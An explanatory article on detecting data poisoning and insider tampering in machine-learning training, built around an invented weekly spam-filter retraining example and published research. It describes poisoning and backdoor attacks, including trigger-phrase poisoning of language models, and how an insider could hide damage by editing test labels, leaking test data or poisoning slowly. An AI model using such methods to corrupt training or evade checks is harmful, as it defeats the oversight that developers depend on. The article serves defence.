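# Detecting data poisoning and insider tampering through accuracy drops, unusual training times and unauthorised data changes

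## What untargeted poisoning is and what traces it leaves

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or deleting training data to alter what a machine-learning model learns. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known attack, in 2006, misled a program that learned to recognise computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed two years later. Both were untargeted, meaning they made the whole model worse, enough to stop people from using it.

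Untargeted poisoning is a crude way to attack a model, and engineers may well notice it even when they aren't looking for attackers. Teams that run machine-learning systems commonly measure accuracy after each round of training, record how long training takes and keep some control over who changes the data, mostly to catch bugs, failing hardware and careless edits. The same records can reveal sabotage, including by insiders, if someone can distinguish it from those ordinary problems.

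### The training cycle

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. For a spam filter, each example is a message with a label, "spam" or "not spam". A training program works through the examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. A training run is one execution of that program, with its data, code, settings and machines. The team then tests the new model on messages it was not trained on and, if the result is good enough, deploys it to sort real mail.

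For many systems the process then starts again. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024), from the European telecommunications standards body, describes a loop in which users correct the deployed model and their corrections become training data for its successor. Spam filters need this loop because spammers keep changing what they write. The loop also requires the team to find trustworthy data every week, rather than only once.

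In an invented example with illustrative figures, a company retrains such a filter every Sunday on 1,000,000 labelled messages. It then scores the new model on a trusted test set, a fixed collection of 10,000 labelled messages, half of them spam. The company keeps this set apart from the training data, and nobody who can change the training data can change the test set. The filter's usual accuracy, the share of messages it sorts correctly, is 97.0%, or 300 mistakes in 10,000. The filter is one of 200 models the company retrains weekly.

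On the way to the Sunday run, someone could interfere at several points:

- At the source, where the company collects messages, many of them written by strangers.
- During labelling, when employees or users mark messages as spam or not.
- In storage, where the labelled messages wait for the next run.
- In the training code, which could drop or relabel messages as it loads them while the stored files stay intact.

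Suppose that on a Saturday someone changes 20,000 labels in the stored data, 2% of the dataset, from "spam" to "not spam". The text of the messages and their total number, 1,000,000, stay the same. Sunday's training run finishes without an error because the training program has no way to distinguish false labels from true ones. The new model scores 96.5% on the trusted test set, with 350 mistakes, 50 more than usual.

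### Why untargeted poisoning lowers accuracy and targeted poisoning need not

Untargeted poisoning aims to make a model worse overall. Researchers also call it indiscriminate poisoning, or availability poisoning, because a filter that makes enough mistakes is effectively unavailable to its users. Targeted poisoning aims to change a model's output only on chosen inputs. For example, an attacker might want the company's filter to pass every message from one fraudulent supplier and otherwise work normally. A backdoor is a kind of targeted poisoning in which a trigger in the input changes the output, such as an odd phrase that makes the filter label any message containing it "not spam".

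The difference matters for detection because of what each attacker is trying to maximise. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, write the untargeted attack as one optimisation problem inside another. Slightly simplified, it is

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\mathcal{V}, \theta^\star) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^\star \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p^{\delta},\, \theta).$$

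The right-hand part is ordinary training, which finds the parameters $\theta^\star$ that give the lowest loss on the clean data $\mathcal{D}$ together with the poisoned examples $\mathcal{D}_p$. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses from the available alterations $\delta$ those that give the trained model the largest error on $\mathcal{V}$, a set of clean examples.

The company's trusted test set is a set of clean examples, so it measures nearly the same error that an untargeted attacker tries to increase. An untargeted attack that works therefore has to lower accuracy on that set. A targeted attacker cares only about error on a few chosen inputs, and a test set of 10,000 ordinary messages may not include any of them, so a backdoor can leave measured accuracy intact.

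The Saturday change counts as untargeted because it singles out no particular message or sender. But a filter trained on spam marked "not spam" will mostly err by letting spam through, so most of the 50 extra mistakes should fall in the spam half of the test set.

NIST calls untargeted attacks "usually detectable" through standard performance metrics because they cause a large degradation. ETSI considers them easy to detect in testing if the data are stable, the team seldom updates the model, and the test set is large and representative. The mail filter fails the first two conditions, because the mail keeps changing and the company retrains every week. NIST's reasoning also applies only to attackers who want to do a lot of damage. A drop of half a percentage point is small, and whether it stands out depends on how much the score normally changes from week to week.

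Large damage, however, is hard to cause. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) reports that existing attacks in which the attacker can access only the training data, including label flipping, are weak and often fail on deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most current systems. Newer methods do lower the accuracy of these networks, but *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) notes that they often need to modify a large proportion of the data, whereas targeted and backdoor attacks generally need to modify less. An untargeted attacker who changes enough records to do real harm therefore leaves a conspicuous mark on the data, and one who changes only a few may do too little harm for anyone, including users, to notice.

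Cinà and colleagues describe one exception to the link with accuracy, called "sponge" poisoning, which makes a model slower to answer rather than more often wrong. A team using the trusted test set would miss it unless they also timed the answers.

### Who can reach the data

An outsider has no account on the company's systems and can only feed data in. For a spam filter that is easy, since anyone can send it mail. NIST describes the 2008 attack as spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate messages. Once the filter had learned from this spam, it treated those words as signs of spam and sent legitimate mail to the junk folder. The attacker wrote the messages, and the victim labelled them, correctly, as spam. Where users also supply labels, outsiders can poison those too. Securelist, a publication of the security company Kaspersky, reports that spam groups tried to skew Google's spam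 classifier by marking large amounts of spam as "not spam".

Outsiders can also reach data that a company downloads. Some public image datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, puts the price of enough control for effective poisoning at roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. None of this gives an outsider the stored labels, the training code or the trusted test set. (Much of the spam that reaches an inbox has nothing to do with poisoning at all. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, treats messages written to slip past a finished filter as a separate class of attack.)

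An intruder is someone who gets in using stolen access, such as an employee's password. What the intruder can reach depends on whose password it is. A data engineer's account might give access to the stored labels, and a developer's to the training code.

An insider is a person or account with legitimate access to the data, code or machines used in training. This includes contractors and the accounts that automated jobs use. An insider can make the Saturday change with ordinary tools in a few minutes. Insiders can also tamper without touching the data, by editing the code or settings of a training run or by interfering with the machines. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024 over interference with model training. An insider may also know which checks the team runs and how far accuracy has to fall before anyone investigates, which most outsiders would have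 to guess.

For this reason, whether a test set can be trusted depends as much on who can change it as on the quality of its data. If the engineer who can rewrite training labels can also rewrite test labels, the 97.0% score is only as trustworthy as that engineer. An intruder with the engineer's password can make the same changes, and the company's systems will record the engineer's name in both cases.

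### Warning signs and alerts

Accuracy, training time and changes to the data can each give a sign of tampering. Each also moves for dull reasons.

| Warning sign | A malicious cause | An innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the trusted test set falls | Someone flips labels in the stored data | Recent mail in the training data no longer resembles the test set |
| A training run is unusually long or short | Someone alters the training code | Another job is using the same machine |
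| Training data change without approval | Someone rewrites labels at the weekend | An engineer fixes bad labels and forgets to ask |

The Saturday change should lower accuracy and leave an unapproved edit. Sunday's run probably won't take longer, because the program still processes 1,000,000 messages.

The innocent cause in the accuracy row is a case of drift, which is a change over time, without an attacker, in the data a model receives or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. The NSA calls the degradation that drift causes natural and expected. In one of its examples, a data supplier switches from miles to kilometres, and the model's answers get worse.

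The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) recommends that operators analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour over time, and gives data drift and data poisoning as possible causes. It also advises them to monitor performance for sudden or gradual changes that could affect security. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) carried both recommendations into a European standard.

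Monitoring means comparing each new measurement with a baseline, the record of normal values. The baseline for the filter's accuracy is its scores from earlier Sundays. If a measurement moves further from the baseline than the team allows, a person receives an alert. An alert when nobody has tampered with anything is a false alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean cases that set off an alert. A missed attack is tampering that doesn't set off an alert.

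By this definition, an alert that turns out to come from a failing disk is a false alarm, even if finding the disk is useful. A team can miss fewer attacks by setting its limits closer to the baseline, but this causes more false alarms, and their number grows with the number of models. At an illustrative false alarm rate of 1%, the company's 200 weekly runs would produce an average of two false alarms a week without any attack, and someone would have to investigate each one.

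## Accuracy drops: choosing the test, the baseline and the threshold

The mail filter's drop in accuracy from 97.0% to 96.5% is useful to the company only if someone measures it before the new model starts sorting mail. The company also needs to know how much the score varies in an ordinary week. The team first builds a trusted test set and restricts access to it. Each Sunday, it scores the new model on this set before release and compares the score with the baseline. If the score is too low, a person gets an alert, and last week's model stays in service until that person finds out why.

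### Building and protecting the test set

The size of the test set limits how small a drop the team can notice. If a model sorts a share $p$ of mail correctly, its score on $n$ randomly chosen messages has a standard error, or typical chance deviation, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a filter that is right 97.0% of the time, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 0.17 percentage points with 10,000 test messages and 0.54 points with 1,000. On the smaller set, a drop of half a point would be indistinguishable from random variation.

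The test messages should resemble the mail the filter receives, though not necessarily in the same proportions. The company's test set is half spam so that it contains 5,000 examples of each class. Two people might label each message independently, with a third settling disagreements. The team should remove copies and near-copies of test messages from the training data, because spammers send the same message thousands of times and a model tends to do well on messages it was trained on.

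A test set drawn at random from the stored training data after the Saturday change would contain about 200 false labels, though it would take less work to build. An insider who can edit the test set directly can hide the drop even more easily, because relabelling 50 of the messages the poisoned filter got wrong brings the score back to 97.0%.

Read access to the test messages is also risky, because an insider who has it can add correctly labelled copies of them to the training data. The filter will then do well on the test while doing worse on other mail. One precaution is to run the test under a separate account that gives the training team only totals. An unexplained rise in accuracy is also worth an alert, since it may mean that test messages have leaked into the training data.

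Spam changes over time, so the test set becomes outdated. When the company replaces part of it, the team should score the model already in service on both the old and the new version. Otherwise it can't tell whether a lower score comes from a harder test or a worse model. The team should also check that the model it releases is the same file it scored, because an insider could swap the model after the test.

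### How far poisoning lowers accuracy

In published experiments, adding 5% poisoned data has reduced accuracy by anywhere from about 1 to 26 percentage points. The size of the drop depends largely on whether the attacker designs each poisoned example or just changes labels at random.

In an early experiment, described in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. They used 100 images of handwritten digits to train it to distinguish pairs such as 7 and 1. To attack it, they took an image of one digit, gave it the other digit's label, and changed its pixels step by step in the direction that most increased the model's error on 500 other images. They updated the model after each step. In their example runs, adding one such image to the training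 data raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

Poisoning about 1% of the training data did this much damage only in favourable runs. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), which reports the same experiments, says that each single-image result was the best of five attempts. Without that selection, the attacker had to control at least 4–6% of the training data to reach the same error.

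Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried to work out the worst that any attacker could do. Their defender first discards outliers, meaning examples that lie too far from the centre of their class, and then trains a support vector machine on the rest. They estimated the worst-case loss as

$$M = \max_{\mathcal{D}_p \subseteq \mathcal{F}} \; \min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} L(\theta;\, \mathcal{D}_c \cup \mathcal{D}_p),$$

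where $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the clean data, $n$ the number of clean examples, $\mathcal{D}_p$ the poison and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of examples that pass the outlier filter. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the permitted example with the highest loss under the current model, then adjusts the model to reduce that loss. The examples it collects make up an attack, and the calculation also gives an upper limit on $M$. The limit is approximate as a guarantee, because it assumes that training and test losses are close and that the filter discards little useful data.

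With an ideal filter that used the true class centres, none of the attacks the researchers tried raised the error on two image datasets above 4%, even with 30% poison. Text was much easier to attack. On IMDB reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, which they attribute to the many irrelevant words an attacker could exploit. A set of spam and ordinary mail from Enron, on which the clean model was 97% accurate, was also easier to attack than the images.

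Real defenders have to estimate the true class centres from data that may include the poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues tested a filter of this kind, 30% poison raised the error on one of the image datasets from 1% to 40%. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) later reported three attacks that evaded a broad range of data-cleaning defences and significantly raised test error on the Enron and IMDB data.

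The damage can vary greatly between datasets. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, attacked logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, on eight datasets. With 5% poison, accuracy fell by an average of 26.0 points on a spam dataset and 1.4 points on a breast cancer dataset. The spam attack added about 70 designed examples to about 1,400 real ones and took 68 seconds to compute. These figures are for a very capable attacker, who knows all the training data and can choose combinations of features that might not occur in any real message.

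Someone who only changes labels at random does less harm. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels on 8,000 images of digits or clothing. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine lost between 1.9 and 7.05 points of accuracy. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost at most 0.75. They also planted backdoors. In 17 of 18 cases, accuracy fell by no more than 1.15 points, although the trigger worked on at least 96.7% of the images.

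| Experiment | Model and data | Poison | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | Support vector machine, digits | One designed image in about 100 | Error rises from 2–5% to 15–20% |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Support vector machine, reviews, ideal outlier filter | 3% designed examples | Accuracy falls 11 points |
| Costa and colleagues | Logistic regression, spam | 5% designed examples | Accuracy falls 26.0 points |
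| Costa and colleagues | Logistic regression, breast cancer | 5% designed examples | Accuracy falls 1.4 points |
| Khan and Abusaqer | Two linear models, images | 5% random label changes | Accuracy falls 1.9–5.15 points |
| Khan and Abusaqer | Random forest, images | 5% random label changes | Accuracy falls 0.55–0.7 points |

The Saturday change is more like the random label changes than the designed examples, so 2% false labels could plausibly lower accuracy by half a point. A more robust model would lose less accuracy, but the smaller drop would also make the change harder to detect.

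On the clothing images, the random forest's accuracy fell by 0.7 points with 5% of labels changed, 0.6 with 10% and 0.2 with 20%. More poison is unlikely to have made the model better. These differences are probably noise, because Khan and Abusaqer trained with one random seed and tested on 2,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.8 points.

### Noise from the test set and from training

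Chance affects the mail filter's score through the choice of test messages and through training itself. The team has to allow for both.

If the scores of 97.0% and 96.5% came from separate random samples of 10,000 messages each, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.25 points. The 0.5-point drop would then be two standard errors, which is suggestive but not rare. But both models sorted the same messages, so the team can compare their answers one by one.

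Suppose, as an illustration, that the new model gets 140 messages wrong that last week's model got right, and gets 90 right that last week's model got wrong. On the other 9,770 messages the models are both right or both wrong, so those messages don't help to decide which is better. If the two models were equally good, each of the 230 changed results would be equally likely to go either way, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{230}$, or about 15. The actual difference is 50:

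$$z = \frac{140-90}{\sqrt{140+90}} = \frac{50}{\sqrt{230}} \approx 3.3.$$

Chance alone would produce a drop this large about once in 2,000 comparisons. Statisticians call this paired comparison McNemar's test.

The test gives the team good reason to believe that the new model is worse than last week's, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with it. Two clean training runs can also produce models of different quality, because many training programs start from random parameters and go through the examples in random order, and the data change from week to week. In the invented example, the scores from clean Sundays have a standard deviation of 0.15 points around the 97.0% baseline, so the drop of 0.5 points is also about 3.3 standard deviations. The two results aren't independent evidence, since both come from the same 50 extra mistakes.

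This calculation requires a well-measured baseline. If the company compared the new score only with last Sunday's, both scores would contain training noise, and their difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.21 points. The same drop would be only 2.4 standard deviations. Using the average score from 20 clean Sundays as the baseline nearly removes this problem. The team should leave out any week it is still investigating, and it shouldn't let the baseline follow recent scores too closely, or slow poisoning could lower the baseline too.

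Training noise can be much larger than 0.15 points. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a small quantum classifier with a mean accuracy of 85.5% over five random starting points and a standard deviation of 8.0 points. Changing 5% or 10% of the attack labels had no effect on accuracy that could be distinguished from this spread. At the highest poison rate, all five runs ended within 0.8 points of the same, lower accuracy. For that model, an unusually small spread between runs would also have been a warning sign. This experimental classifier is probably much noisier than most production models.

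Costa and colleagues repeated their attack on five random splits of each dataset. On the spam data, accuracy fell by an average of 26.0 points, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the drop would be obvious. On a dataset of glass fragments, the average drop was only 1.5 points, less than its standard deviation of 1.9. A team therefore can't take its threshold from someone else's experiment. It can estimate the noise by training several times on the same data with different random seeds, but results from past clean Sundays are a better guide because they also reflect ordinary changes in the data.

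A larger test set would make the paired comparison more sensitive, but it would not reduce real differences in quality between training runs. The team could reduce their effect by training several models on each week's data and averaging the scores, if it has enough computing capacity.

### Setting the threshold and blocking release

A threshold two standard deviations below the baseline would be 96.7% for the mail filter. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them fall below it. The company's 200 weekly runs would then produce four or five false alarms a week if the other models behaved the same way. A threshold of three standard deviations, 96.55%, would reduce this to about one false alarm every four weeks. The score of 96.5% is just low enough to trigger an alert at that threshold. If attacks are rare, most alerts will still be false alarms.

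The normal distribution may make extreme weeks look rarer than they are, so the team should also check how often its past data would have crossed each threshold.

One reasonable arrangement is to send an alert at 96.7% and block release at 96.55%. During a block, last week's filter stays in use and will miss some of this week's new spam, so someone will sometimes want to override the block. Whoever does so shouldn't be the person who prepared the data or ran the training. Meanwhile, the team can train a replacement on an earlier version of the dataset.

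### Errors in each class

Overall accuracy combines different kinds of mistakes, which may move in opposite directions. In the invented example, the filter misses 4.2% of spam, up from 3.0% (210 messages, up from 150), and wrongly blocks 2.8% of legitimate mail, down from 3.0% (140 messages, down from 150). The total number of mistakes rises by only 50 because the filter has become more lenient with all mail, as one would expect after the Saturday change.

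The paired comparison also gives a stronger result for spam alone. Suppose that 105 of the 140 new mistakes are spam messages that the filter now misses, and that it now catches 45 spam messages it used to miss. The result is $60/\sqrt{150}$, or about 4.9, compared with 3.3 for all messages together. Among legitimate messages, the filter makes 35 new mistakes and corrects 45 old ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

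Watching each class matters even more when a class is rare. Getting every example of a class wrong can lower overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the test set. Dahme (2026) makes this argument in *Poisoned Acoustics*, using a model that identifies vehicles by their sound. Trucks were 2.7% of the recordings. After Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, the model classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

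The figures are somewhat inconsistent, because misclassifying nearly all the trucks should have lowered accuracy by more than two points, unless the clean model already got most of them wrong in some other way. But the limit is simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on this experiment. If 40 messages in the company's test set were fake invoices, a filter that missed all of them would lose at most 0.4 points of accuracy, which isn't enough to block release.

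*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found a similar gap with poison shares from 0.1% to 20%. The poisoned classifiers still performed well on clean data, but they missed more of the malware that had been modified to avoid detection.

Each class a team watches adds another comparison, and so another chance of a false alarm. A team that watches many classes may need a stricter threshold for each one, or a rule that a class must show a drop in accuracy two weeks in a row before the team raises an alarm.

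### Adding up small drops

A threshold on each week's score can overlook a small drop that lasts. The cumulative-sum rule deals with this by carrying part of each shortfall over to the next week:

$$S_t = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{t-1} + (\text{baseline} - \text{accuracy}_t) - k\bigr), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t > h.$$

The sum starts at zero. Each week the team subtracts the new score from the baseline, subtracts an allowance $k$ for ordinary variation, and adds the result to the sum. Good weeks reduce the sum, but it can't go below zero, so a long run of good scores doesn't hide a later decline.

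The table applies the rule to illustrative scores. Here $k = 0.075$ points, which is half a standard deviation of the mail filter's clean scores, and $h = 0.6$ points, which is four standard deviations.

| Sunday | Accuracy | Shortfall | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.9% | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 0.2 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 96.9% | 0.1 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 96.7% | 0.3 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 96.8% | 0.2 | 0.525 |
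| 6 | 96.7% | 0.3 | 0.750, alarm |

None of these scores would block release on its own. Together they set off an alarm on the sixth Sunday.

The value of $k$ determines which drops the rule ignores. A common choice is half the lasting drop that the team wants to detect, so 0.075 suits a drop of 0.15 points. Raising either $k$ or $h$ reduces false alarms, but a larger $k$ lets small declines continue unnoticed and a larger $h$ delays real alarms.

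If clean scores are independent and normally distributed, the settings in the table give about one false alarm per model every 340 weeks. A lasting drop of 0.15 points would set off an alarm after about eight weeks on average. A threshold of three standard deviations on each week's score would take about 44 weeks to catch the same drop, but would give about half as many false alarms.

The rule is slower than a single-score threshold at detecting sudden damage. If the false labels stayed in place after the Saturday change and the score remained at 96.5%, the sum would reach 0.425 on the first Sunday and pass 0.6 only on the second. A single-score threshold would detect the damage a week earlier, so it makes sense to use both.

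### Checking the data before and during training

Teams can also use accuracy to decide whether to accept new data. Nelson and colleagues proposed such a defence for spam filters, called reject on negative impact (RONI). The team trains one model with a new message or batch of messages and another without it, then scores both on trusted messages. If the new data lower accuracy by more than a set amount, the team rejects them.

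The method assumes that poison always makes a model less accurate. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) reports that the method could stop some untargeted attacks but failed against an adaptive targeted attack.

Its main drawback is the amount of computing it needs. If the company received 50,000 new messages a week, testing each one separately would take 50,000 extra training runs. One message among a million would also have too little effect to measure. The team could instead use much smaller trial models and test the messages in batches, perhaps one for each source. With 50 batches, it would need 51 trial runs, one for each batch and one without any new data.

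Testing in batches works best when the poison comes from one place. If someone spread 20,000 false labels evenly over 50 batches, and each batch did equal damage, each would lower the filter's accuracy by 0.01 points, or one test message. The check would miss the Saturday change, because that change alters messages the company has already accepted. To catch it, the team would have to test changed records as well as new ones.

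Monitoring the loss takes less computation, because the training program already calculates it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017) proposed this check in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* for models that a team keeps retraining on new data. A poisoned example usually has a high loss because its label conflicts with what the model has already learned, so the program records a warning whenever an input's loss exceeds a set limit. If there are too many warnings, the program checks the model's accuracy on trusted data. It raises an alarm if the result is abnormal and otherwise resets the count.

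In a test on handwritten digits, Yang and colleagues found that every poisoned input had a clearly higher loss than any normal one. They call the method preliminary, and digits are an easy case because people rarely disagree about the right label. A mail filter would also have high losses on accidentally mislabelled emails and new kinds of spam.

Hong and colleagues added 100 poisoned images to a training set of clothing pictures and measured gradients, which determine how strongly each example changes the model's parameters. The poisoned images produced larger gradients than the clean ones, and the difference was greater when the model had already learned the clean data.

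The company could use this by running last week's filter over the stored data before Sunday's training. If that filter disagrees with 3% of correct labels, it would normally disagree with about 30,000 of the 1,000,000 labels. After the Saturday change, it would also disagree with about 97% of the 20,000 false labels, for a total of about 48,800. These figures are illustrative. A rise from 3.0% to 4.9% is much easier to see than a half-point drop in accuracy, and the team would see it before spending money on training.

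The check has to use a model trained before the attack, because a model trained on false labels may learn to reproduce them and so have a low loss on them. In Steinhardt and colleagues' experiments on image data, the trained model fitted the poisoned examples almost perfectly except when there were very few of them.

### Late labels and language models

Unlike the trusted test set, mail that arrives after release doesn't already have correct labels. Users may correct a mistake days later or never, and spammers can submit false corrections. In the meantime, the team can watch the share of mail that the filter marks as spam. If 40% of incoming mail is spam, then with the error rates in the example, the filter would mark 40.6% of messages as spam before the attack and 40.0% after it. Ordinary changes in the amount of spam could easily hide that difference.

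It is better to run the old and new filters on the same incoming mail for a few days and have people label the messages that the filters classify differently. This is the paired comparison again, but only these messages need labels, because the others can't show which filter is better. Labelling a random sample is simpler but less sensitive. With a sample of 200 messages a day, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so only a large drop would stand out.

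Language models are often given tasks that have no single correct answer. Developers can still measure a model's average loss on text kept out of training. The loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that come next. They can also use questions with checkable answers, such as arithmetic problems, or programming tasks scored by running tests. For open-ended writing, people or another model can compare answers from the old and new versions, and the wins and losses replace the 90 and 140 messages in the paired comparison. The same model may answer a question differently each time, so the team should ask each question more than once.

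These substitutes can also miss damage. Developers often judge image generators by the Fréchet Inception Distance, a score that compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) changed how often two features appeared together in the training images, without changing how common each feature was. The generators learned the false association, but their quality scores stayed close to those of clean models. A team would notice the change only by measuring how often those two features appeared together.

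## Unusual training times and what they can reveal

The company can check how long Sunday's training run took without a test set, before it scores the new model. In the invented example, the run usually takes 200 minutes. If it takes 260, someone may have added data, altered the training code or used the machines for something else. But runs also slow down for many ordinary reasons, and some kinds of poisoning don't change the training time at all. No published study seems to have tested training time as a way to detect poisoning, so the evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

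### What counts as training time

A training program adjusts the model in steps, using one batch of examples at a time. Suppose the mail filter's program uses batches of 500 messages and makes three passes through the data. With 1,000,000 messages, it needs 2,000 steps for each pass and 6,000 in total. At 2 seconds per step, that takes 200 minutes. In general, the elapsed time is

$$T = T_{\text{wait}} + \frac{E N}{B}\, t_{\text{step}},$$

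where $N$ is the number of examples, $E$ the number of passes, $B$ the batch size and $t_{\text{step}}$ the time per step. $T_{\text{wait}}$ covers waiting for machines, loading data and recovering from interruptions. For the mail filter it is normally close to zero.

Processor-hours measure how much computing a run uses. The filter trains on eight processors, and a normal run uses about 26.7 processor-hours. On four processors, a run would take roughly twice as long but use about the same number of processor-hours.

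The team can also save the whole loss curve and note how many steps the loss takes to settle. It usually falls quickly at first and then levels off. Labels that are hard to learn can slow this down, but they can't lengthen the filter's training run, because its program always makes three passes. They would lengthen the run if the program stopped only when the loss had settled.

The table shows how several causes would affect the filter's run.

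| Cause | Steps | Time per step | Elapsed time | Processor-hours | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% more messages, correctly labelled | Up 2% | Same | Up 2% | Up 2% | Nearly the same |
| 20,000 false labels, no new messages | Same | Same | Same | Same | Higher |
| One slow processor | Same | Up | Up | Up | Same |
| A wait before the run gets its machines | Same | Same | Up | Same | Same |
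| One pass instead of three | Down by two thirds | Same | Down by two thirds | Down by two thirds | Ends early |
| A lower learning rate (smaller adjustments per step) | Same | Same | Same | Same | Falls more slowly |

Elapsed time alone is therefore a poor baseline. The team can calculate exactly how many steps the settings and the row count require, and should compare the actual number of steps with that figure. It should compare the time per step with that of earlier runs on the same kind of machine with the same software versions.

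### How tampering could change the timing

Adding rows to the training data lengthens a run roughly in proportion to the number added, whether the rows are new or copies of old ones. The Saturday change adds no rows, so it would not lengthen the run in this way.

Altered code may also have little effect on training time. Code that changes 20,000 labels as it loads them does almost no extra work. Code that skips 50,000 messages is easier to catch, because it removes 300 of the 6,000 steps and shortens the run by 10 minutes. A changed setting can do harm without affecting the number of steps or the running time. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary accuracy fell by 8.0% when the learning rate was cut to a tenth of its usual value and the number of passes stayed the same. The paper was testing a defence, but an insider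 could make the same edit to damage a model.

A hidden job on the same machines can slow training a great deal. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked a simulator of training speed by running a background program that repeatedly multiplied large matrices on one of the 64 processors in a training job. The whole job took 1.16, 1.40 or 2.03 times as long, depending on how often the program ran, because the other 63 processors had to wait for the slow one.

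Someone could also start a separate, unscheduled training run, perhaps to replace the approved model with a poisoned one. Sunday's run would then look normal, and only a list of all the company's runs would show the extra one.

### Whether poison makes learning slower

Models may learn some untargeted poisons faster than clean data. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, trained an image classifier on 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. In each version, the attack had altered every training picture, usually too slightly for a person to notice, and left the labels unchanged. They recorded the first pass through the data after which the training loss was below 0.5, along with the best test accuracy the model reached in 100 passes. The model's best accuracy tended to be lower on the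 poisons it learned faster.

They suggest that when all the pictures in a class carry the same added pattern, the network learns the pattern instead of what the pictures show. A team might then see the training loss fall unusually early while accuracy on the trusted test set stays low. That combination is more informative than the length of the run. But the correlation is across different poisons, so it doesn't give the difference in training speed between poisoned and clean data. The attacks also altered the entire dataset, far more than the 2% altered in the Saturday change.

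Targeted poisoning may not change how fast a model learns. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) altered pictures of dogs so that a classifier would mistake one particular bird for a dog. They trained 72 models on clean data, 72 with 0.5% poison and 72 with 5%. All three groups learned at the same rate, with indistinguishable accuracy curves on training and validation data. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody could detect the poison from such curves. One attack on one target is limited evidence for such a broad claim, but 72 runs per group should have revealed any large difference.

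In language models, some targeted poisons take effect later than ordinary learning. Wan and colleagues added 100 mislabelled texts mentioning James Bond to a training set of roughly 5,000 examples, so that the model would treat negative texts containing the name as positive. The attack worked on 21.4% of test texts after two passes through the data and on 92.8% after ten. Ordinary validation accuracy was only 4.5% lower after two passes than after ten. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, found the same pattern in a model that classifies film reviews, where ordinary accuracy rose quickly and levelled off while the attack was still gaining strength.

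A team could weaken such an attack by stopping training early, though this would reduce the model's accuracy. But the team couldn't observe the delay, because it would need to know the trigger phrase to measure the attack's success.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) offers some theoretical support for the idea that poison has a stronger effect as training continues. It derives a power law for how far a small share of poisoned data moves a model's parameters away from those of a clean model late in training. "Training time" here means progress through training, so the result doesn't imply that a poisoned run takes longer to finish.

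The experiment by Wan and colleagues is probably the closest to the Saturday change, because it used contradictory labels on about 2% of the data. Its results suggest that the loss on individual examples is worth checking early in training. After two passes, half of the poisoned examples were among the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss. After six passes, the model had learned most of the false labels, so finding half of the poisoned examples would have meant discarding 53.2% of the data.

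For the mail filter, the first pass is the best time to look, since the program computes the loss on each message before it has learned from that message. Suppose that late in this pass the average loss on correctly labelled messages is 0.10. If the filter gives a false label a probability of 3%, the loss on that message is $-\ln 0.03$, or about 3.5. With 2% false labels, the average becomes

$$0.98 \times 0.10 + 0.02 \times 3.5 \approx 0.17.$$

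In this illustration, the Saturday change raises the loss by about two thirds while the run still takes 200 minutes.

### Ordinary reasons for slow and failed runs

Large training jobs usually divide each step among many processors. In synchronous training, all of them must finish before the next step begins, so the slowest one determines how long the step takes. Engineers call a processor that delays the others a straggler.

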